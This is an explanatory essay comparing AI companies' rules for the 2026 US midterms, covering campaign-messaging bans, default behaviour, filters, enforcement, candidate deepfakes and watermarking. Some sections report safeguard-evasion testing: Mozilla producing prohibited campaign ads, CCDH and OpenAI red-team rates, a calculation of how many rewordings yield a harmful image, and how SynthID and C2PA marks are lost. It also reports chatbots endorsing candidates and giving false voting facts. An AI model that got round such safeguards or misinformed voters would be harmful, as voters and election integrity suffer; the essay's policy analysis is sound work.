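# Why AI Companies' Election Rules Differ

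## What an AI company's election rules consist of

AI companies decide for themselves, within the law, how people may use their models around an election. Their rules determine whether a campaign may use a model to write its ads, whether anyone may make a realistic picture of a candidate, how a chatbot answers questions about polling hours, and whether it may recommend how to vote. The large companies had different rules at the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. By then chatbots were a common source of information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cited a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. On the eve of the vote, McQue also reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending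 candidates.

"Rules" here means several different things, and it helps to follow one request through them. Suppose a congressional campaign asks a chatbot for a fundraising email to send to 40,000 supporters. Campaigns are certainly customers: according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), a digest of a Washington Post story, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for a subscription to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. (A subscription can serve for planning as well as for emails, so the figure does not show that 39 campaigns broke a rule.)

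### One email, five places for a rule

When the campaign opened its account, it accepted a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a company's models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists "political campaigning" as a prohibited use but doesn't define it. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, explains that the ban covers scaled campaign messaging, meaning advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure that someone produces or distributes in bulk. The page gives campaign emails as an example. OpenAI allows internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver. The ban includes implied advocacy, so it probably covers bulk requests for money too.

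Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has no such ban. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits false statements about candidates, fabricated endorsements, concealed sponsorship and automated messages that hide their artificial origin, and an honest fundraising email involves none of these. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes testing with 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive but does not mention campaigning, so it also permits the email, which OpenAI forbids.

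Whether the chatbot writes the email depends instead on its default behaviour, which is how the model answers when neither the user nor a developer has given it special instructions. Companies shape this in training. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec contains a few hard rules that apply to everyone and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI adds that the Spec describes how the model should behave, while the usage policies describe how people should use it. It also acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the output.

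That concession matters a good deal for the fundraising email. A model can hardly apply a ban that depends on scale, because it can't tell from a request for two hundred words of copy whether one person will read them or 40,000. An early test showed how much a model's behaviour can differ from its company's policy. In January 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, then used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce personalised campaign ads for several imaginary voters within about five minutes. The test is old and is weak evidence about ChatGPT today, but the same mismatch can occur at any company that writes its policy separately from training its model.

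A company can also set rules in the product it builds around the model. Anthropic puts instructions on political neutrality in Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. Claude.ai also shows a banner when someone asks about registration or polling places, with a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI has gone further by connecting ChatGPT to election data. ChatGPT can get registration deadlines from Democracy Works and, after the polls close, vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Google also uses Democracy Works as a supplier, according to the nonprofit's *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

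Automated filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, and a company can have it block an answer or flag it for review. Anthropic warns its customers that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A filter can also alter the result instead of blocking it. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of election interference, OpenAI now returns a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image.

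The last component is action against the account. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, or end their access. OpenAI may restrict or terminate access, and it hears appeals. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, the user gets a notice, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the AI products or on the whole Google account. Losing access to the whole account is a heavier penalty for a campaign that also keeps its email and files there. A ban on scaled messaging probably has to be enforced at the account level, because a single request for an email looks innocent until the same account has produced four thousand variants of it.

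### Chat apps, developer access and downloadable models

A company controls all five of these things in its own chat app, but fewer when it sells access through an API, which lets other firms build the model into their own software. Plenty of political work could be done through APIs. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. A vendor of such a service would normally write its own system prompt and design its own screen. Anthropic's banner is a feature of Claude.ai, so the vendor's users would not see it.

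OpenAI draws this line in its public commitments. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it promises not to allow its models, in any deployment, to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". It makes further promises only for its own consumer products. For example, OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Developers have made no such promise and may instruct the model to argue from a point of view.

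When a vendor builds on an AI company's API, the company still controls the contract, the model's training, any filters it runs on the traffic, and whether to cut off the vendor's access. But it deals with the vendor and may know nothing about the campaign the vendor serves. Both leading companies try to address this in their written policies. Anthropic applies its policy to end users and to customers who come through cloud resellers. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models.

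A company gives up almost all of this control when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It can train the model carefully before release and attach a licence, but after that a campaign with its own computers can retrain the model as it likes, and there is no account to close. The licence terms for Meta's Llama models, for example, prohibit the "creation or promotion of disinformation" (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*), but Meta has no way to watch what someone does with a copy.

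The companies also sell different products, which explains much of the variety in their rules. In the table, "inside" a chatbot means the chatbot looks things up on the web without a separate search engine.

| Company | Text | Images | Voice | Search | Social network | Advertising | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Inside ChatGPT | No | In ChatGPT, but no political ads | gpt-oss |
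| Anthropic | Claude | No | No audio model of its own | Inside Claude | No | No | No |
| Google | Gemini | Yes | Yes | Google Search | YouTube | Yes | Gemma |
| Meta | Meta AI | Yes | Yes | Inside Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Yes | Llama |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Yes | Yes | Bing | LinkedIn | Yes | Phi |
| xAI | Grok | Yes | Yes | Inside Grok | X | On X | Older Grok models |
| Midjourney | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
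| ElevenLabs | Through other firms' models | Through other firms' models | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic has no image model, so it needs no policy on which candidates one may draw. OpenAI had no reason to decide whether to accept political ads until it began selling ads in 2026, when it decided to refuse political ones. Google and Meta (2026) run large advertising businesses and accept political ads if advertisers disclose certain uses of AI. OpenAI and Google were answering different questions about different businesses, so OpenAI's refusal is not simply a stricter version of Google's disclosure rule.

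### From broad bans to narrower ones

The companies started out cautious. By March 2023, as Futurism reported, OpenAI's policies banned political campaigning and lobbying, and the company was working on a classifier to catch such use. It explained in January 2024 that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) set out the same ban, and its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated it a month before the presidential vote. Google's *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* announced limits on the election questions that Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, would answer, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft, ChatGPT and Grok were pointing people to official sources. Anthropic later narrowed its ban, in 2025, to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. According to its *Usage policy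 update*, users had said that the blanket ban got in the way of policy research and civic education. OpenAI kept the words "political campaigning" but by 2026 was applying them to bulk advocacy. ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which used to send voters elsewhere, now answer election questions from live data.

### Four ways to differ

Two companies can differ in their written rules, in the default behaviour of their models, in enforcement (what they do about a breach), and in how much they disclose about the other three. It is usually unsafe to infer one of these from another. Mozilla found a product with a strict written rule and a model that complied with requests the rule prohibited. By contrast, under Google's 2024 restrictions, Gemini declined ordinary questions about the election, though asking them broke no rule. Two companies with identical policies also treat people differently if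 only one of them closes accounts.

Enforcement is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. In June 2026, 24 civil-society organisations told technology executives in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) that "policies are not enough". They asked the companies to renew a 2024 industry accord on deceptive AI content and to publish figures before and after the November vote. The figures would include counts of voting questions and show how many election-related problems each company had found, through which channel, under which rule, and what it had done about them. With such figures, outsiders could tell whether a company applies the rules it publishes.

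Even the history of a written rule can be hard to recover. OpenAI's usage policies include a changelog with fourteen entries going back to February 2021, none of them about elections or campaigning. Someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the meaning of the ban had narrowed.

Bernard, writing for Tech Policy Press on 10 June 2026, compared what the companies had disclosed about the midterms. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a statement, and Google had an updated elections page that touched on generative AI. Bernard found OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements notably similar. Both companies draw on Democracy Works, both have teams that look for influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway opinion that hide who is behind them), and both count refusals to discuss political topics against a model when they measure bias. Bernard questioned that last choice because it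 isn't obvious why a refusal would indicate bias. There were fewer differences. Only OpenAI had the ban on scaled messaging and the refusal of political ads, and Anthropic described its tests in more detail.

Google's page dealt mainly with reliable information and with labeling AI-made media. Bernard noted that it did not discuss guardrails against deceptive content in Gemini or in the company's image and video generators. Defaults can evidently differ between one company's products. In a quick test, Bernard found that Google's default search still left out AI text on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode answered election questions.

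Three months later, Google filled part of the gap by announcing "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images" in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). It did not specify which images. OpenAI updated its statement on 20 October.

In February, Meta also published an election statement, but it covers advertisements, labels and the company's social networks, not safeguards for Meta AI or Llama. Microsoft had issued nothing new for this cycle when Bernard wrote, although in 2024 it had described to the US Senate how it attached signed records of origin to images from its main AI tools. A company can have election rules without publishing such a statement. ElevenLabs, the French developer Mistral and Snap all had policies specific to elections. Midjourney has one of the broadest bans. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies,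 quotes it as forbidding images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI, and he cited a San Francisco Standard report that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

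## What counts as political campaigning

OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning by name. Anthropic had a much broader ban in 2024 than OpenAI has now, but has since replaced it with rules against deception. Both companies prohibit using a chatbot to fake an endorsement, but they disagree about honest messages that a campaign produces in bulk or aims at particular voters.

### OpenAI's one-line ban

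A single line in OpenAI's usage policies bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". (Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.) It appears alongside academic dishonesty, fraud and scams in a list of uses that OpenAI treats as manipulating people, deceiving them or interfering with their rights. Read on its own, the line seems to bar campaigns from using ChatGPT to campaign at all.

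OpenAI's help page narrows prohibited political campaigning to campaign messaging at scale, whether in writing, audio or pictures. OpenAI supports other campaign work, including briefings, event logistics, summaries of polls and public records, coding, cybersecurity, legal compliance, data analysis for budgets or policy, and brainstorming slogans. The prohibited uses include texts, robocalls, push notifications, social media posts and comments, personalised ads, and chatbots that talk to the public. A campaign also may not connect the messages to another company's distribution tools, or ask the model which voter, donor or audience should get which message. These limits apply to everyone, including volunteers who mass-produce posts for a candidate.

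Much depends on the word "scaled", which OpenAI doesn't define with a number. The test seems to be whether software produces or sends the words that voters receive, not just how many people they reach. OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building "a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging content or automates distribution". It allows a candidate to draft a speech with ChatGPT, even if the speech reaches ten million people on television, because a person delivers it. But it prohibits a batch of a few hundred text messages. It also prohibits individualised or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

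Whether something counts as political campaigning is easy to decide for robocalls and hard to decide for a single item. The prohibited examples include campaign emails and posts in general, which taken literally rules out even one post, but the definition would allow it. If a campaign manager writes a post with ChatGPT and publishes it by hand to two million followers, it is one piece of text but also mass communication. A leaflet or a newspaper column raises the same difficulty. Scripts are permitted if a person will deliver them, but it is unclear whether this covers an actor in a television ad.

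The mismatch between the wide ban and its narrow meaning goes back to 2023. That year, a user complained about it on OpenAI's developer forum in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. According to the post, earlier rules had explicitly banned fundraising emails. Then Kim Malfacini, of OpenAI's trust and safety team, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". After the newspaper contacted OpenAI, the company revised its rules to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". Its separate publishing policy still banned content related to political campaigns. By October 2025, OpenAI's policy referred simply to "political campaigning", and by early June 2026 the company had put the current definition on its help site.

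OpenAI seems to have meant roughly the same thing for over three years, though its formal policy only sometimes stated that meaning. This is awkward for a campaign because the usage policies and the help page have different standing. The usage policies have an effective date, a link to the previous version and a form for requesting news of changes. The help page shows only when OpenAI last edited it, and OpenAI describes the examples there as non-exhaustive. A campaign that drafts its speeches in ChatGPT is therefore relying on a page that OpenAI could rewrite at any time. That page explains campaigning but not lobbying, which the policy prohibits in the same line. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to its policies. Nothing in the text prevents a campaign from asking for one, although OpenAI's example concerns national security.

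OpenAI says the limits are meant to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". Since April 2025, it has also relied on the ban to address the risk that its models could persuade or manipulate people, possibly enough to help swing an election. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing new models for this risk before release, and would instead handle it through its terms of service, including the restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people used the models after release. The exact wording of the ban therefore matters more than it did before.

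### How Anthropic's ban grew and then shrank

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023, on 6 June 2024, on 26 June 2024, in September 2025 and on 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed campaigning among the uses it prohibited for businesses, alongside covert surveillance and social scoring. The ban covered "creating targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums", as well as political advocacy and lobbying. Anthropic seems to have applied it to individuals too, although read literally it would have let a private person, but not a consultancy, ask Claude for a campaign letter. In February 2024 Anthropic explained that it didn't allow anyone to use Claude for targeted political campaigns, and that candidates could not build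 chatbots that pretended to be them. Its reason was that generative AI was still new and called for caution.

In June 2024 the ban moved into the standards for all users and became much wider. Anthropic now told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and it counted requests for votes, money or public support as promotion. Its ban on lobbying also covered campaigns to sway public opinion on specific legislation. The rule was remarkably broad for a writing tool. Read literally, it prohibited asking Claude to help with a letter to the local paper in favour of a cycle lane, because that would promote a position, though Anthropic can hardly have wanted to stop such letters.

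Anthropic described its policy change inconsistently. In a note added to its February post, it said it had clarified the definitions of lobbying and campaigning, and Anthropic (2024) again referred to clarity shortly before the presidential election. After the vote, Anthropic wrote that it had expanded its policies. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a help article for customers, summarised the main changes without mentioning politics. "Expanded" is the more accurate description, although the 2024 text was also clearer than its predecessor.

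Anthropic narrowed its broad ban in 2025 after users complained. It wrote in August that it had considered the ban appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content might influence democratic processes, and that it still took those risks seriously. From 15 September 2025, it prohibited deception, disruption of elections, and voter targeting, which means using data about individuals to decide who receives which political message. Anthropic objected separately to what it called "misleading" and what it called "invasive", and the rule on targeting dealt with invasiveness. In the wording Rijo quotes, the rule prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and it applied even if every message was true.

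The ban on personalised targeting is missing from the text in force since 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced that text on 8 October and described most of the changes as clarifications. Anthropic had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its existing rules against this were spread across several sections, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. It presented the changes to its elections section as the latest in a series of refinements. But dropping the targeting ban is more than a clarification, because it allows campaigns lawful and honest work that Anthropic had refused them a year earlier.

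Journalists described the new version in opposite ways. In *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, Shanklin (2026) said Anthropic was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo told campaigns that the blanket ban on personalised targeting had ended. Both descriptions are partly right, since Anthropic wrote more detailed rules about fakery and removed its rule about targeting.

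Anthropic announced the new text before the midterms, but it took effect nine days after the vote. The September 2025 version, including its ban on targeting, still applied on election day, so most midterm campaigns never worked under the looser rule. If a campaign used Claude in late October to sort voters by their personal data and tailor messages to each group, it broke the rule then in force, even though Anthropic had already published the version without the ban. The timing may have had nothing to do with the election. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice in 2026 and a month in 2025, and both look like ordinary notice periods.

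### Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney

Google's generative AI policy and Meta's Llama licence test whether a use is deceptive. Anthropic's policy now does the same, but in far more words. A campaign could probably write honest emails in bulk with Gemini or Llama without breaking either company's terms. Mistral has rules specific to elections. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI, so its customers have to work out what its general terms allow.

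Midjourney bans images for political campaigns regardless of scale or deception, so even a single honest poster for a school board candidate is prohibited because its purpose is to influence an election. Anthropic's 2024 policy was similar. Midjourney gives up less with this rule than Anthropic did, because an image generator has fewer uses in policy research or civic education than a chatbot.

### Five requests from one campaign

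Suppose a state senate candidate's staff want five things from an AI model: a draft speech, 500 emails adapted to different groups of voters, a decision about which voters should get which email, a chatbot for the campaign's website, and a fake endorsement from a popular mayor. The table shows what the written rules allow, which may differ from what the model does in practice.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic on election day | Anthropic since 12 November 2026 |
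|---|---|---|---|
| Speech draft | Allowed | Allowed if accurate | Allowed if accurate |
| 500 segmented emails | Prohibited | Prohibited if the segments come from data on individuals | Allowed if accurate and open about the sender |
| Choosing who gets which email | Prohibited | Prohibited if the choice uses data on individuals | Probably allowed |
| Public chatbot | Prohibited | Probably allowed if users know it is AI | Allowed if users know it is AI |
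| Invented endorsement | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The speech is the simplest of these cases if the campaign uses it only once. OpenAI permits a draft that the candidate will read out. But if her staff then paste three paragraphs of it into a mass email, they have adapted the text for scaled messaging, which is a violation. OpenAI would see nothing unusual in the original request.

For the emails, OpenAI's answer is clear. It prohibits segmented messages, and 500 versions would count as scale on any reading. Anthropic's answer is now yes, with one doubt. The doubt comes from Anthropic's rule against automated messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". Candidates have always signed letters that their staff wrote, and nobody regards this as concealment. If Claude writes the email, the candidate's name is at the bottom and there is no mention of AI, it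 isn't obvious whether the campaign has concealed anything or has just kept quiet. Anthropic explicitly requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and has no matching requirement for emails, which suggests that silence is acceptable. A cautious campaign would add a line about AI anyway. (Anthropic doesn't define "at scale" any more than OpenAI does.)

Rules on choosing recipients are harder to apply. OpenAI prohibits assessing which "individual voter, donor, supporter, or audience" should get a message, but it allows campaigns to analyse data and summarise polls. A staff member may therefore use ChatGPT to learn that renters in the district worry about electricity bills, and then decide to write to them about it. She breaks the rule if she asks ChatGPT to make that decision, so whether her request is allowed can depend on how she phrases it.

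Anthropic no longer has a rule specifically about campaign targeting, but some of its general rules might still apply. It prohibits targeting people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, including through data collected earlier. It also prohibits rating individuals on their "social behavior" without their knowledge or consent. Campaigns commonly score voters by how likely they are to turn out, partly from public records of who voted in past elections, and this might count as rating social behavior. These rules are in a section about surveillance, censorship and law enforcement, so Anthropic was probably not thinking of turnout scores when it wrote them, but a campaign's lawyer could not be certain that the scores are allowed.

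OpenAI prohibits campaign chatbots outright. Anthropic asks only that they disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic's rules are harder to apply to a chatbot that talks as if it were the candidate. In February 2024, Anthropic gave this as its first example of something it would not allow. Its current policy prohibits systems that "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate". If the candidate has approved the chatbot and it announces that it is an AI, it doesn't seem to misrepresent where it comes from. But it could still invent a position on property tax that she has never taken, which might count as a fabricated statement even if nobody on the campaign intended it.

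Both companies prohibit the fake endorsement from the mayor. OpenAI lists fake endorsements as an example of banned campaign messaging, but even one violates its general ban on deceit and impersonation, which doesn't depend on scale. Anthropic prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real official, "including fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". It is unclear whether "not disclosed as synthetic" applies only to synthetic media or to the whole list. If it applies to the whole list, a label reading "AI-generated" might make the fake endorsement permissible. Anthropic can't have intended that for an endorsement meant to win votes. The reading makes more sense for satire, which Anthropic exempts from its separate rule on impersonation as long as the joke is clearly disclosed.

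### Restricting scale or restricting deception

On paper, the two companies agree about the speech and the endorsement but disagree about the three tasks in between, all of which the campaign could do without lying. Whether to restrict those tasks depends on what one thinks is dangerous about AI in a campaign.

One argument for restricting scale is that persuasion can do harm without falsehood. Before chatbots, a campaign had to pay people to write 500 versions of an email, which limited how finely it could tailor its appeals. Now the cost is close to nothing. Opponents and the press can hear a candidate's speech and answer it, but hardly anyone outside the campaign sees more than one of the 500 emails. The candidate can stress rent control to tenants and not mention it to landlords. A rule against deception doesn't prevent this, because every sentence can be accurate.

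Restricting scale also spares the company from judging whether political claims are true, because it can enforce the limit by counting messages. Anthropic, by contrast, prohibits misleading information about candidates, parties and policies. Parties fight elections over questions such as whether a bill "cuts" a health programme or slows its growth, and a company that closes an account over the word has taken a side. This seems to me the best argument for OpenAI's approach, although OpenAI doesn't make it on its help page.

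One objection to a ban on scaled messaging is that campaigns normally send similar messages to many people, so the ban treats an honest reminder to supporters like a network of fake accounts. It also probably hurts small campaigns most, because well-funded ones can hire writers. The 2023 forum post noted that fundraising firms write most political fundraising emails, each for dozens of campaigns, and raised the question of whether such a firm could use OpenAI's models at all. Under the present definition, it clearly could not, at least to write the emails.

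OpenAI says the ban gives society time to adapt, but it was already trying to stop scaled use in 2023, and it gives no date or sign for judging when society has adapted. Campaigns can also easily switch to Claude or Gemini to write the same emails, and the more they do, the less extra time the ban gives the public.

A rule against deception prohibits something almost nobody defends. It covers a single forged endorsement as well as a thousand, and it leaves people free to write about politics. It also fits the misuse Anthropic reported in 2026, which involved fake accounts and fake news sites. Such a rule seems to get in few people's way. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That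 is roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections.

The figure is weaker evidence about how much deception there was, because a count of violations depends on what the rules prohibit. Under the June 2024 text, every request to argue for a candidate or a policy would have counted as a violation, and the same conversations would almost certainly have produced a much higher number. The figure also leaves out any deception that Anthropic did not recognise.

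The main practical problem with this approach is recognising deception, because it usually isn't in the text. An email praising a candidate's record on schools is honest if her campaign sends it, but deceptive if a foreign contractor sends it in the name of an invented parents' group. Claude might get the same request in both cases. As Rijo noticed, Anthropic's previous policy provided for penalties if the company learned of a violation, whereas the latest one lets it act if it suspects one. This will probably catch more fake parents' groups, but it will also put some honest campaigns at risk of losing access by mistake.

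The other objection is that voter targeting is invasive, as Anthropic itself said in 2025. A campaign could use purchased data to work out which voters have a serious illness, then send each of them a truthful email about the closure of the local hospital. This would deceive nobody, but while some voters would be glad of the information, others would be appalled that the campaign knew about their illness. Anthropic's privacy rules prohibit gaining access to health data without permission, so they might well prevent this. They would be less likely to stop a campaign that did the same with magazine subscriptions and the age of people's cars.

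Neither company relies on a single test. OpenAI prohibits deceit at any scale, and Anthropic's rule on automated messages applies only at scale. If a company had to choose one test, deception would be better, since a limit on scale alone would allow the mayor's fake endorsement. A ban on honest bulk messages is worth adding only if tailored emails harm voters in a way that ordinary mass emails don't, and OpenAI's help page gives no reason to think so beyond the need for time. The case for restricting targeting is stronger, because it rests on the use of personal data and doesn't depend on whether the emails change votes. Anthropic's September 2025 rules allowed a campaign to write as many honest emails as it liked but not to use personal profiles to choose who received them. That was a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic has not shown that it failed.

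## Images, video and voices of candidates

The companies disagree about campaign text mostly over honest messages, but with pictures and sound the main worry is forgery. A deepfake (a realistic synthetic image, video or recording) can show a real candidate doing or saying something she never did. Companies that make image, video and voice models use four different rules against this, which people often lump together as a "deepfake ban". Anthropic has no image, video or voice models, but its ban on fabricated statements would cover using Claude to write the script for a fake video.

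### Four rules for one picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a named senator accepting an envelope of cash. The company could refuse under a rule against depicting real people. Software can apply that rule fairly easily, but the rule would also block a harmless picture of the senator cutting a ribbon.

The company could instead refuse only deceptive depictions. It would reject the envelope picture and allow the ribbon picture, and perhaps also an absurd one of the senator riding a pig. The system would have to predict how viewers will interpret a picture without information about where the user will post it or with what caption.

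Another option is to draw the scene in a visibly unreal style, such as a cartoon. The cartoon is still an accusation that the senator took a bribe, but nobody can pass it off as evidence.

The company could also provide the realistic photograph and mark it as AI-made, with a visible label or a hidden signal. Marking doesn't stop anyone from making or posting the picture. It helps only if somebody checks the file and viewers learn the result.

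OpenAI has used all four. In early 2024 it announced that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, would "decline requests that ask for image generation of real people, including candidates", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*. It dropped that rule in March 2025, when it released a new generator. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* quoted OpenAI's explanation that the change made room for educational, historical, satirical and political speech. Adult public figures who didn't want ChatGPT to depict them could opt out. An opt-out works better for a presidential nominee, whose staff will hear about it, than for a first-time candidate for county clerk.

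OpenAI still prohibits deceptive depictions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things the company's safeguards should catch, which is much narrower than all depictions. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI added the cartoon rule, which applies to requests for images that show election interference or may discourage voting. The rule doesn't cover candidates as such, so the announcement gives no reason to expect a cartoon when someone asks for a picture of a senator giving a speech.

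The other companies have chosen different combinations.

| Company | Rule on depicting candidates | Altering or marking the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed since 2025 unless deceptive, part of scaled campaigning, or the person has opted out | Cartoons for some election scenes; SynthID and C2PA |
| Google | Allowed unless deceptive; extra limits on misleading election images | SynthID |
| Meta | No published safeguards for Meta AI; Llama's licence prohibits disinformation | Labels on posts that carry C2PA data; disclosure in political ads |
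| xAI | No clear election policy | No election-specific rule known |
| Midjourney | No images for campaigns or to influence an election | No election-specific rule known |
| ElevenLabs | Election-specific policies and some guardrails | No election-specific rule known |

Google also now lets politicians use a likeness detection tool on YouTube, Bernard reported. The tool looks for a person's face in uploaded videos, so it can find a fake made with any company's model, but only after the video is online.

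xAI's chatbot, Grok, became known for candidate images in 2024. That August, X changed Grok after five secretaries of state complained that it had given false information about ballot deadlines. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*, reported that the change added a link to an official voting site but did not seem to address images. Users were flooding X with Grok's fake pictures of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump at the time. xAI still had no clear election policy almost two years later, so it may never have written a rule for this.

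### Tests of the generators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested several generators before the 2024 elections. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but the results show which rules were easy to apply at the time. For *Fake Image Factories*, published in March 2024, the Center gave 40 prompts asking for false or misleading election images to each of four tools: ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests, and Midjourney did so in 65% of its 40 tests.

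ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator refused every request for a picture of a candidate. But the four tools in the study produced false scenes of voting, such as ballots in a rubbish bin, in 59% of tests. A filter can easily catch a name like "Joe Biden", but a picture of a bin full of paper has many harmless uses. OpenAI's cartoon rule of October 2026 deals with the kind of request that got through in 2024.

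The same group tested voice cloning in *Attack of the Voice Clones*, published in May 2024, a few months after a robocall imitated Biden's voice. They asked six tools to make eight politicians say five false things about elections, and got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 attempts, or 80%. Only ElevenLabs blocked American and British politicians, but it cloned politicians from the European Union. Blocking particular voices requires an up-to-date list, and a US midterm has thousands of candidates.

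For current image models, the most detailed figures come from OpenAI itself. Its system checks a request at several points:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it violates policy.
2. A separate monitoring model checks the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the image generator.
3. The generator draws the image.
4. The monitor examines the finished image and can block it before the user sees it.

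OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to get around the rules. In the political category, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models produced a harmless image 90.4% of the time, and the system blocked a harmful one 9.2% of the time. A harmful image got through in 0.35% of cases, compared with 1.06% for the previous version. This difference rests on very few images, as the percentages are consistent with one failure in 282 prompts for the newer version and three for the older one. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences it found in the rate of harmful images shown was statistically significant.

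These results aren't comparable to the 41% from 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted images it considered disinformation, while OpenAI's automated grader counted violations of OpenAI's own policy, which allows many pictures of politicians. OpenAI also put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a catch-all category, where the failure rate was 1.64%. Its political results may therefore omit some of the fakes a candidate would most fear.

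A forger needs only one good picture, so a persistent user may succeed even if the safeguards rarely fail. If one attempt in 282 succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 200 different wordings would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful image. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI might close the account first.

### How SynthID and C2PA mark a file

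Since some fakes will get through, companies also mark what their models produce. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark. After the generator has made a picture, a neural network adds the watermark by very slightly changing the brightness and colour of the pixels. A second network, trained together with the first, estimates how likely it is that a picture contains the watermark. During training, Google's engineers crop, compress and recolour the marked pictures so that the second network learns to recognise the watermark after such changes. SynthID also marks individual video frames and adds an inaudible watermark to audio.

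The mark is in the picture itself, so renaming the file or taking a screenshot doesn't remove it. But detection is statistical, and the detector's operator has to choose a threshold. A low threshold catches more damaged marks but sometimes flags genuine photographs.

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that maintains it, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. It works more like a sealed letter:

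1. The software that makes the image writes down facts about it, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret cryptographic key and stores this record in the file's metadata.
4. Anyone can then use the signer's public certificate to check who signed the record, and recompute the hash to check that the image hasn't changed.

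If someone edits the image in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a file can carry its editing history. If the software doesn't support C2PA, the old record either disappears or no longer matches the image.

| What happens to the file | SynthID | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies it unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Usually survives | Lost |
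| Someone crops or compresses it | Usually survives | Lost or invalid, unless the software signs a new record |
| A website removes the metadata on upload | Usually survives | Lost |
| Another AI model redraws it | Often lost | Lost |

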